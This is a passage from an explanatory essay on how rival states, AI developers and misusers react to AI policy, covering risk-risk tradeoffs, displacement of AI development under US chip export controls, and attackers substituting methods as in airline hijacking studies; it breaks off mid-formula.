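# How rivals, developers and misusers react to AI policy, and what that does to risk comparisons

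## What does a risk-risk comparison assume, and when does the assumption fail?

Risk-risk analysis judges a protective measure by comparing the risk that policymakers want it to lower with the other risks that it raises or lowers. Scholars of health and environmental regulation in the United States developed it, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, using cases like a pesticide ban that leads farmers to spray something worse. Arguments about artificial intelligence now often take the same form. A government considers licensing the largest AI models, or pausing their development, to make accidents and misuse less likely. Critics reply that the measure would let a less careful country or company take the lead.

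But the people in charge of that other country or company will hear about the measure and may change their plans because of it. The danger they pose then depends partly on the policy, and an analyst who uses the same figure for it throughout may get the comparison badly wrong.

### Target risks, countervailing risks and side benefits

Most of the vocabulary of risk-risk comparison comes from Graham and Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). The target risk is the one a measure's sponsors want to reduce, and a countervailing risk is one that rises because of the measure. For a patient who takes pills for high blood pressure, the target risk is a heart attack or stroke, and the pills' side effects are a countervailing risk.

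Airbags are a good case because there are counts of both the lives they saved and the deaths they caused. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites US government figures from 1997 showing that, since airbags were introduced in the 1980s, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is about 80 lives saved per death on the driver's side and five on the passenger's side. Wiener thought it almost certain that three decades of American risk regulation had helped more than they had hurt, but he was more interested in designs that avoid the tradeoff, such as an airbag that protects adults without killing children.

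Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new risk is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. If both are the same, they call it a risk offset. For example, when regulators banned cyclamate sweeteners as a cancer hazard, consumers turned to saccharin, which studies then linked to cancer as well. A risk substitution exposes the same people to a different kind of harm. Putting less chlorine in tap water, for instance, reduces cancer but increases infectious disease. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of their book, reports that its chapter on drinking water concluded that the extra disease would probably far outweigh the gain. A risk transfer moves the same harm to different people, as when a policy of recycling lead batteries shifts lead poisoning onto smelter workers and their neighbours. In a risk transformation, both the harm and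 the people affected change. Stricter fuel-economy standards make the air cleaner for everyone, but they also push buyers towards smaller cars, whose occupants are more likely to die in a crash.

In 2002 the legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz pointed out in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* that this scheme misses a measure's accidental benefits when analysts search only for countervailing risks. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, for example, were meant to clean the air but also cut deaths from carbon monoxide accidents and suicides. Rascoff and Revesz blamed the one-sidedness on the method's history. It rose to prominence during two periods of anti-regulatory politics, after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and after the Republican victory in Congress in 1994, when many of its users were looking for reasons to regulate less.

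Graham and Wiener had noticed such benefits but expected them to be rarer than side harms because of lobbying. A well-organised group presses officials to reduce a risk it faces, and the officials have little reason to notice when that risk shifts to people who aren't represented in the discussion. They thought no comparable process produces benefits by accident. Rascoff and Revesz replied that this could explain at most the transfers and transformations that lobbying causes, where the harm moves to somebody else. It does not explain offsets or substitutions.

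Rascoff and Revesz have the better of that exchange, and Wiener's later work gives side benefits a place of their own. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, set the fall in the target risk plus any side benefits against the costs plus the rise in countervailing risks:

fall in target risk + side benefits, compared with costs + rise in countervailing risks

Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, maintains that the 1995 book already called for considering both kinds of side effect. In practice, studies do this less consistently. Sovacool (2024), in *The low‐carbon risk society*, collected 75 examples of risk tradeoffs from the literature and identified 36 in solar power, electric cars and home insulation. He acknowledges that he leaves out the benefits and so shows only half of the picture for each technology.

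### Hazards that respond

Even the full formula needs a number for each risk, and the source of that number matters a great deal. The chance that an earthquake strikes a city is the same whatever building code the city adopts. The code changes how many people die, and engineers can estimate by how much.

Stern and Wiener place hazards along a spectrum according to how much their sources react to protective measures. Earthquakes and asteroids are at one end because their sources do not react. Towards the other end are sources that do, such as pathogens that evolve, companies that reorganise their business around a regulation, and terrorists who look for ways around protective measures. Stern and Wiener criticise risk analysts for too often assuming that a measure changes the risk without the source reacting to the measure.

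Risk-risk analysis has always considered some of the ways people respond to policy. Shoppers switched to saccharin when another sweetener was banned, and motorists kept old, inefficient cars because fuel standards raised the price of new ones. The economist Kip Viscusi argued that safety caps on medicine bottles made parents more likely to leave the bottles within a child's reach. Gray and Hammitt (2000) warn that restricting a pesticide may lead to the use of other pesticides, more pests, and more expensive fruit and vegetables, which people then eat less of, and that these effects may cancel some or all of the benefit.

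Shoppers respond to a price or a product, without considering the regulator's aims or guessing at its next move, so an analyst can expect them to behave much as they did last time. Officials in a rival government, by contrast, study the policy itself, form a view about what will follow it, and may have reasons to hide or exaggerate their own plans. Past behaviour is a weaker guide to what they will do, partly because the policy may be the first of its kind.

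A strategic adversary is an actor whose aims differ from the policymaker's and who observes a policy and chooses in light of it. It need not be hostile. A friendly government with its own AI industry fits the definition. The reaction is the change in behaviour that the policy causes, and an endogenous risk is one whose size depends on how people respond to the measure taken against it. Terrorism specialists had to face this problem early, because an attacker who finds one target well guarded can choose another.

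The three groups that react most to AI policy are states, developers and misusers. A government that sees another country slow its AI industry down may hurry to overtake it, or may take the chance to slow down too. Developers, the companies and laboratories that build AI models, respond to laws and to one another. They can relocate work or cut safety testing to keep pace, or they can adopt a competitor's safety practice once customers or regulators come to expect it. Misusers are people who want AI for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. When a company blocks a dangerous request, some of them will look for a way round the block or try a different model, and others will give up.

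Rivals, developers and misusers want different things and see different parts of a policy. A misuser may run into the effects of a licensing law within a day without ever having heard of it. A foreign ministry may respond when the law is announced, months before it applies to anyone.

### A licensing rule, with invented numbers

Suppose a country with a large AI industry is considering a rule requiring developers to get a licence and pass safety tests before they train their most powerful models. Every number in this example is invented. One point stands for a one per cent chance of a catastrophic AI accident within ten years. Without the rule, the country's own developers account for 8 points and a rival country's developers for 4, which makes 12 in total.

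The rule's supporters estimate that testing would cut the domestic risk from 8 points to 4. The law doesn't apply to the rival, so they leave its risk at 4. The total falls from 12 to 8, so the rule looks good.

The supporters calculated p(policy), the probability of catastrophe given a choice of policy. That is reasonable for the domestic part of the risk. For the rival's part, they used a fixed-probability estimate, which stays the same under every policy they compare. This would be right for an asteroid, which doesn't react to policy. For a rival, they need p(policy, reaction to policy), because the reaction can raise or lower the probability of catastrophe.

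Suppose the rival's leaders try to get ahead while the licensed companies wait for approval, by spending much more on their own laboratories and skipping tests. The rival's risk rises from 4 points to 10, which brings the total to 14, higher than with no rule. Suppose instead that they had been racing mainly because they feared falling behind. If that fear eases and they introduce their own tests, the rival's risk falls to 2 and the total is 6.

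| Situation | Domestic risk | Rival's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Rule, rival carries on as before | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Rule, rival speeds up | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Rule, rival reciprocates | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The change in the total has two parts. The direct effect is what the rule does if the rival's behaviour does not change, which is 8 − 12 = −4 points in both cases. The reaction effect is what the rival's change in behaviour adds, which is 14 − 8 = +6 points if it speeds up and 6 − 8 = −2 points if it reciprocates. The net effect of the rule is therefore +2 points if the rival speeds up and −6 if it reciprocates. The safety tests work equally well in both cases, so an expert could know everything about them and still be unable to say whether the rule makes the world safer.

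The rival's 4 points in the first row of the table also reflect a reaction, in this case to a neighbour that has no licensing rule and is perhaps moving fast. Doing nothing is a policy that others react to, so the comparison should be between p(rule, reaction to the rule) and p(no rule, reaction to having no rule).

Adding the two countries' risks only approximates the chance of at least one accident. If the accidents are independent, the sum is slightly too high because it counts the case of two accidents twice. With no rule, the exact figure is 1 − (0.92 × 0.96), or 11.7 per cent instead of 12. The other three rows come to 7.8, 13.6 and 5.9 per cent instead of 8, 14 and 6. The ranking does not change, and the error hardly matters for risks this small. It would matter for large ones. Two risks of 50 per cent add up to 100 per cent, but the chance of at least one accident is 75 per cent.

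Independence is the shakier assumption, because one stolen model or one widely copied design flaw could cause accidents in both countries. Wiener's 2020 essay argues more generally that joint risks need not equal the sum of the separate ones, since hazards can strengthen or weaken each other. The sum also assumes that an accident in either country would be equally bad and endanger the same people. If that is true, the rival's extra risk is an offset in Graham and Wiener's sense. If an accident would mostly harm the country where it happened, the extra risk would be a transfer, and the country that made the rule might accept it more readily than a neutral observer would.

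### Helpful reactions count too

Reactions to a policy can be good or bad, but analysts can easily overlook the good ones. An analyst who asks whether a rival will race ahead, but not whether it might follow suit, repeats the mistake that Rascoff and Revesz described, with people's behaviour instead of pollutants. In the licensing example, that analyst would count the row that ends in 14 and miss the row that ends in 6.

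Stern and Wiener's discussion of the Iraq war describes both kinds of reaction to a single act. Soon after the 2003 invasion, Libya admitted to a nuclear weapons programme and agreed to dismantle it, and Bush administration officials credited the example of Iraq. Sceptics replied that Muammar Gaddafi had reportedly been seeking a deal since the Clinton years. Iran and North Korea seemed no more cooperative than before, and the war may have led them to speed up their own programmes to deter an American attack. Even afterwards, it is hard to say which of these changes the war caused. An estimate made before the war from one country's likely reaction would have been of very little use.

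Some published estimates of AI risk already give more than one number per hazard. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the following five years. The experts judged each risk under two scenarios, one with no new AI-specific safeguards from governments and organisations and one with "pragmatic mitigations". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in the first scenario, but only five stayed above that level in the second. Saeri and colleagues stress that these are averages of opinion, not measured frequencies. The estimates still have the form p(policy), because they give the probability of catastrophe under each of two policies.

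One risk on the list, "competitive dynamics", is itself a reaction, in which developers or states release unsafe systems in their hurry to get ahead. The experts put the chance that it leads to catastrophe at 16.6 per cent without new safeguards. With mitigations, their estimate falls to between 5 and 10 per cent, and all 24 risks stay above 5. A drop of that size is plausible if all competitors adopt the mitigations together. If one country adopts them alone, its rivals might ease off or press harder, so the figure could end up below or above 16.6. The other risks on the list would change too, since developers in a faster race have less time to check their systems for dangerous capabilities.

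## Does restricting AI development in one place move it elsewhere?

In the licensing example, the rival had its own laboratories and chose how fast to run them. A restriction can also fail more directly, through displacement, when the restricted activity moves to another place, actor, tool or time. For example, a company that can't get a licence at home might train the same model abroad. Critics of AI regulation often give displacement as a reason not to regulate at all. Whether they are right depends on how much of the activity moves and how dangerous it is afterwards.

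AI development can move to another country, as when a Chinese laboratory that cannot import American chips rents them in Malaysia. It can move to another company if one developer gives up a project and a competitor takes over its chips and customers. A developer that is short of chips can also stay where it is and try another technical route, such as training its model on the answers of a better one. Sometimes the work happens later. Misusers who switch tools after a refusal are displaced too, but unlike developers, they only need to find one model that works.

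### The displacement test

Suppose a rule removes activity that carries a risk of x. A share L of the activity moves instead of stopping, and the moved part is k times as dangerous as it was before. It then carries a risk of k × L × x, so the net reduction is:

x − kLx = x(1 − kL)

The licensing rule cut the domestic risk by 4 points, so x is 4. If 30 per cent of the activity behind those 4 points moves abroad, where weaker oversight makes it twice as dangerous, kL is 0.6 and 40 per cent of the benefit, or 1.6 points, remains. If the moved activity is four times as dangerous, kL is 1.2 and the rule raises the total risk by 0.8 points.

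Displacement cancels the policy's whole benefit when kL equals 1. If k is 2, that happens when half of the activity moves, and if k is 10, when only a tenth does. If k is below 1, the policy reduces risk even when everything moves. Most arguments about displacement are about L, the share of activity that moves, and k, the relative risk of that activity in its new location, gets less attention than it deserves.

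When a rule only postpones a project, for example, L is close to 100 per cent and the net reduction is x(1 − k), so the rule reduces risk only if the work is safer when it happens later. If a year of safety research makes the postponed model 20 per cent less likely to cause a disaster, k is 0.8 and the delay removes a fifth of the risk. If the developer spends the year stockpiling chips and then rushes, k could be above 1, which would mean the delay increased the risk.

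L can be negative, because foreign developers may adopt a country's rule in order to sell there, which reduces risky activity abroad as well as at home. The formula does not cover a rival that reacts by speeding up its existing projects, because x does not include that risk.

### Renting chips abroad

The best test case so far is the set of US restrictions on exporting AI chips to China. The government has expanded these controls intermittently since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. American officials mainly want to keep advanced AI from strengthening China's armed forces and intelligence agencies, so the controls are not safety rules like the one in the licensing example. But they do restrict AI development in one country, and the restricted companies' responses are well documented.

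The controls made it illegal to ship Nvidia's best chips to China without a licence, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad and use them over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian site's summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts this remote access at the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.

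Some Chinese companies may have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. According to Quartz (2026), an opening appeared in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the end of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, tried to close it with guidance on 31 May 2026. It told exporters that, under a requirement older than the Diffusion Rule, they still needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or parent company in China (BIS, 2026).

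From Washington's point of view, L was large here but k was probably below 1. When a Chinese laboratory rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip still belongs to an owner who depends on American suppliers. The US government can press that owner to end the contract, but it has no similar leverage over the owner of a Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

In November 2026 the US government used that hold when BIS announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such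 companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

BIS clearly expected people to look for ways round the rule. Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure US regulators use to rate chips. That is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading work across them. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips have arrived. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies there are exempt if suppliers report the sales. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

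The rule still leaves some room for displacement. On the day it took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Chinese companies can therefore keep renting computing in small, unconnected blocks, which are good enough for answering users' questions but a poor substitute for the many thousands of linked chips developers use to train their largest models. BIS also exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, so somebody will have to check that a cluster rented for recommendations isn't training a language model.

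Restrictions on Chinese companies do not stop companies elsewhere from using Chinese models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so a European or American company can run one on its own Nvidia chips without supplying computing power to anyone in China.

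### What Moonshot and Z.AI did next

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, seems to have tried several ways to get Nvidia chips within a few weeks. On 6 November Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described its search for chips in European data centres, which US law still allowed. Four days later Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, the deal is small. At the usual eight chips per server, it covers 256 chips, equivalent to about 640 H100s.

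Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia the same week the US announced the new rule, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

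In that case, the same models would still arrive, but later. This is only a forecast, and it depends on a complete loss of access, which had not happened when the sources spoke. People close to a Chinese AI company may also have reasons to overstate or understate the damage the rule does. The cancelled Indonesian deal is better evidence because it is something Moonshot reportedly did, within days of the announcement.

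Other customers will use the chips that Chinese companies give up. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. The rent for one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, which is consistent with a loss of Chinese customers, though rents also change for other reasons. If American developers take over the capacity, the activity will have moved to another company. Someone whose target risk is Chinese military power would consider that a success, but someone worried about AI accidents in general would first want to know whether the American developers are more careful than the Chinese companies they replaced.

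Chinese developers had also used distillation to make up for missing chips. In distillation, a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one, which saves much of the work of finding good answers from scratch. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models for distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to block the practice, with some success. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to safeguards against distillation and said the new limits on computing power could push the release into 2027.

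Z.AI built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, a shortage of large clusters may have pushed Z.AI towards methods that need fewer chips. This would be a lasting form of displacement, since Z.AI would keep the knowledge whatever happened to its chip supply. But developers everywhere want cheaper models, and Z.AI might well have done the same work without controls.

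### Huawei's chips

Chinese companies can also buy chips at home. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, held more than half of the domestic AI chip market. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI laboratories, now runs some of its models for users on Huawei chips, but it still seems short of computing power. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports in November that DeepSeek had begun to cut off long conversations and cap daily use for people who don't pay.

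Huawei's AI chips depend more on foreign manufacturing than they appear to. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how Huawei breached export controls by using a Chinese proxy company to get about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. RAND estimated that their combined computing power equaled that of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips. This was far more than smugglers had brought in, since even the highest estimates for a typical smuggling operation were in the tens of thousands of chips.

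Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, cite estimates by their research group, Epoch AI, that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B one, so those sales needed about 2.4 million dies. The TSMC dies could in principle account for all of them, although Chinese factories also make some. Much of the apparent switch to domestic chips may therefore be the result of a single failure of enforcement. If so, the switch will be hard to sustain once the TSMC stock runs out, unless Chinese factories can make enough dies to replace it.

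Cottier and Bye also estimated how much computing power Huawei has gathered at its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings in satellite images, then worked out how much heat the units could remove and so how much power the computers inside could draw. They used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that about 81,000 H100-equivalents were in operation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

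Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the top of the interval would give it only about 12 per cent. Cottier and Bye think only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed closely are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. In Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because the export controls hold back the improvements that matter most.

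### How much moved?

Because they can rent chips, Chinese laboratories are less short of computing power than Horinger alone would suggest. The estimated 1 million H100-equivalents available through remote access in 2026 is about 12 times Horinger's capacity, and more than the roughly 690,000 H100-equivalents in all the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March. These figures come from different analysts and may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that the November rule was aimed at the largest channel of displacement.

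Much of the restricted activity therefore moved, though much of it did not. Nobody can reliably estimate L from this, because that would require knowing roughly how much computing power Chinese laboratories would have had without any controls.

Brookings attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that China's AI build-out is about 15 to 20 per cent of the American level. At that level of investment, Chinese companies would have trailed in computing power even if Nvidia could sell them any chip they wanted. But the controls could explain part of the investment gap, because companies spend less when they cannot buy the best chips.

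China was building its own chip industry before the 2022 controls, so some of Huawei's later growth would have happened anyway. The government set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019. The controls probably sped up the company's growth by pushing Nvidia's Chinese customers to Huawei, but they also cut Huawei off from the best foreign factories, and the evidence does not show which effect was larger.

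American policy has also changed direction. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, reports that in January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, moving from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case decisions under strict conditions. The rule on overseas data centres followed ten months later, at about the time the safeguards against distillation were starting to have an effect. When Z.AI misses a deadline after these changes, even the company may not know how much of the delay to attribute to each.

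### Does safety regulation drive developers abroad?

Export controls deny chips to foreign companies, but most proposals for AI safety regulation would place duties on developers, including domestic ones. Opponents predict that developers will leave or that the industry will decline. At a summit in Paris in 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

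Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, claims instead that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. That may be true of some markets, but Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. Money can also flow into a large, rich market despite its regulations. Developers' past behaviour is a better guide than either prediction.

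It is easy to find examples of AI companies threatening to leave a place over regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later opened an office in Dublin.

California's restrictions on self-driving cars pushed some testing to Arizona. In December 2016 Uber began testing its cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. When the state revoked the cars' registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators blamed the safety driver's inattention and said that Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight contributed.

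The same crash might have happened in San Francisco, so it does not prove that k was above 1, but it is the sort of outcome people fear when they expect regulation to push work towards careless places. L was small, however, because Waymo and other companies kept testing in California with permits, and Uber got one a few months after it left.

Companies more often withhold products. In 2024 Meta kept versions of its Llama models that could interpret images out of the EU, and Apple delayed a set of AI features there until the following year. Meta complained of unpredictable European regulation, and Apple blamed the EU's competition law, so neither case clearly shows a reaction to safety rules. Europeans had to wait or do without, which is a drawback of regulation, but both companies went on developing the products in the United States, so the work of building the models did not move.

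Some companies have instead applied a strict jurisdiction's rules everywhere. When the EU's new data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to consumers worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, and it is most likely when one version of a product is cheaper to run than two. Safety testing of AI models could work the same way. If a developer has to check a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it in Europe, and sells the same model in Brazil, users in Brazil also get a tested model. This would make L negative. A developer can still prevent this effect by keeping a model out of Europe, as Meta did.

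Whether a company can avoid a rule by moving depends largely on what the rule applies to. California's permit applied to cars on Californian roads, so Uber could avoid it by taking its cars out of the state by lorry. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put a model on the European market, wherever they are based. OpenAI would still have had to comply if it had moved every employee out of Europe, unless it also gave up its European customers.

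### A comparison with carbon leakage

Economists have tried for decades to measure a similar displacement in climate policy. If one country makes its steelworks pay for carbon dioxide, foreign steelworks may win some of their customers and emit more. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home, which is the same as kL. If foreign steelworks replace 20 per cent of the lost production and emit 1.5 times as much per tonne, the leakage rate is 30 per cent and 70 per cent of the benefit remains.

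Economic models usually forecast carbon leakage rates well below 100 per cent. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed these forecasts in 2014 and found an average of 14 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent with a charge on the carbon in imports. Such a charge resembles the AI Act in that a company can't avoid either by moving abroad if it still wants to sell to the same customers.

Evidence on whether environmental rules have moved emissions abroad is mixed. In a 2019 study, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan searched trade data for signs that the EU's carbon market had moved manufacturing emissions abroad and found none. But Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found in 2015 that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set targets only for richer countries, had raised the carbon content of those countries' imports from countries without targets by about 8 per cent. Abiri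 cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness.

Carbon leakage from Europe may have been low partly because the policy was mild. Carbon prices were low for many years, and the EU gave free permits to the industries it thought most likely to move. Steel and cement plants are also slow and expensive to replace, whereas Moonshot could look for chips in Europe and Indonesia within the same month. Carbon leakage is weak evidence about where developers will rent their computing power. It is better evidence about whether whole companies will move, since an AI developer that relocates has to persuade its researchers to move too.

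## How do people who want to misuse AI adapt to safeguards?

If one chatbot refuses a fraudster's request, the fraudster can try another a minute later. Economists call this substitution, and it limits what a safeguard on any one tool can achieve. If someone is set on an attack, the safeguard prevents only the difference between the harm they could have done with the blocked tool and the harm they can do with the next-best one. That difference is zero if the next-best tool is just as good, just as cheap and no riskier to use.

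Many people who try to misuse AI are not so determined. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people would use a company's model for cybercrime. Eighty are casual misusers who would each do 1 unit of damage, and 20 are determined criminals who would each do 10, for a total of 280. When the company trains its model to refuse, the casual misusers all give up, but the criminals switch to a model that lets them do three quarters as much damage, or 150 units in total. The company has stopped 80 per cent of the misusers but prevented only 46 per cent of the damage. If the other model is as good as the blocked one, the damage falls by only 29 per cent. A developer that judges its safeguards by the number of people they stop will therefore overestimate how much damage they prevent.

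### Metal detectors and hijackings

The classic measurement of substitution comes from research on terrorism. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, after several years of frequent hijackings. The economist William Landes later estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 without mandatory screening and a higher chance of arrest. Only 11 took place in that period (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005, *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*).

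Landes counted only hijackings, but Enders and Sandler (1993) also studied other kinds of attack in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*. They used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model that predicts each type of attack from the recent history of all types, to see whether one type tended to rise as another fell. They then tested whether the levels shifted when governments introduced each of six policies.

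After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, and so did incidents involving diplomats. But kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which terrorists held hostages in a building all increased. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) points out that kidnappings and sieges are plausible substitutes for hijackings because they can also bring ransoms, prisoner releases and wide publicity. It adds that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings, so some attacks were replaced by worse ones. Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies, terrorists attacked embassy grounds less and diplomats outside them more.

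A 2006 review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, the reviewers found about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant, but that does not prove it was zero, especially as four of the five studies used data from the same two decades. Counting incidents also treats a kidnapping of one person as equal to the hijacking of a full airliner.

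The fall in hijackings is better established than the claim that it caused the rise in other attacks. Enders and Sandler had data on total attacks but could not track individual attackers, and many hijackers of the period only wanted a free flight to Cuba, which a kidnapping would not have given them. Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to return or prosecute hijackers. Guerrillas in Argentina were kidnapping foreign executives for ransom, and would probably have done so regardless of security at American airports. Still, hijackings and other hostage-taking often moved in opposite directions over the following years too, as they would if attackers were substituting one for the other.

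### Casual and determined hijackers

Dugan and colleagues tried to separate hijackers who gave up from those who did not. They divided about 800 attempts from before 1986 into terrorist hijackings, in which hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands, and all others. For each group, they estimated how the hazard rate for hijacking attempts changed after the measures of early 1973. This rate is the chance per unit of time that the next attempt happens, given that it has not happened yet.

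The hazard rate fell by about 63 per cent for non-terrorist hijackings and by about 47 per cent for terrorist ones. Only the non-terrorist fall was statistically significant, so Dugan and colleagues concluded that the measures had deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists. However, they had only 123 terrorist cases, compared with 700 others, and they acknowledge that the difference between the groups only weakly supports their conclusion. Terrorists may have responded almost as much as other hijackers.

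There are good theoretical reasons to expect a difference, though. In the model that Dugan and colleagues use, a crime is attractive when

p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost

where p is the criminal's chance of success and the cost is what failure would bring, such as prison. They estimate that the chance of success for a hijacking that began in the United States fell from 30 per cent to 5 per cent after the 1973 measures. At 30 per cent, hijacking is attractive if success is worth more than 2.3 times the cost of failure. At 5 per cent, it has to be worth more than 19 times the cost. Most people who want money or a flight will stop well before that. Someone who is willing to die for a cause may not.

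Safeguards can also discourage people who never encounter them. Dugan and colleagues describe Robert Holden's 1986 study of American hijackings from 1968 to 1972, which found that each successful hijacking for extortion led on average to two more attempts, typically within weeks. Failed hijackings had no such effect. A measure that makes attacks fail therefore also prevents some imitations, and an analyst who looks only for substitution will miss this benefit.

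None of these effects lasted without further work. Around 1978 hijackers began to use weapons that the detectors missed, and hijackings increased again for a few years. In 2001 terrorists used four hijacked planes to kill almost 3,000 people. But governments kept tightening security, and *The Terrorist Threat to Transportation Targets and Preventive Measures* (Jenkins, 2023) reports that terrorist hijackings had almost disappeared by 2020.

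### Protecting one country at another's expense

Attackers can change their target as well as their method. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes an attacker who can carry out only one attack and chooses the target for which value multiplied by the chance of success is highest. For example, a port worth 10 to the attacker, with a 50 per cent chance of success, scores 5. A stadium worth 6, with a 70 per cent chance, scores 4.2, so the attacker chooses the port. If new guards cut the chance of success at the port to 30 per cent, its score falls to 3 and the attacker chooses the stadium instead.

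Whether the guards have helped depends on how much the defender would lose in an attack on the stadium, and the defender may value the stadium very differently from the attacker. Bier shows that extra protection for a minor target can leave the defender worse off, even if the protection is free, because it diverts attacks to a more important target.

When the two targets are in different countries, each government has a reason to protect itself at the other's expense. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2009), in *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures*, model this with a fixed terrorist threat. If the terrorists have no preference between the countries, the share of the threat that falls on the home country is

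foreign defence ÷ (home defence + foreign defence)

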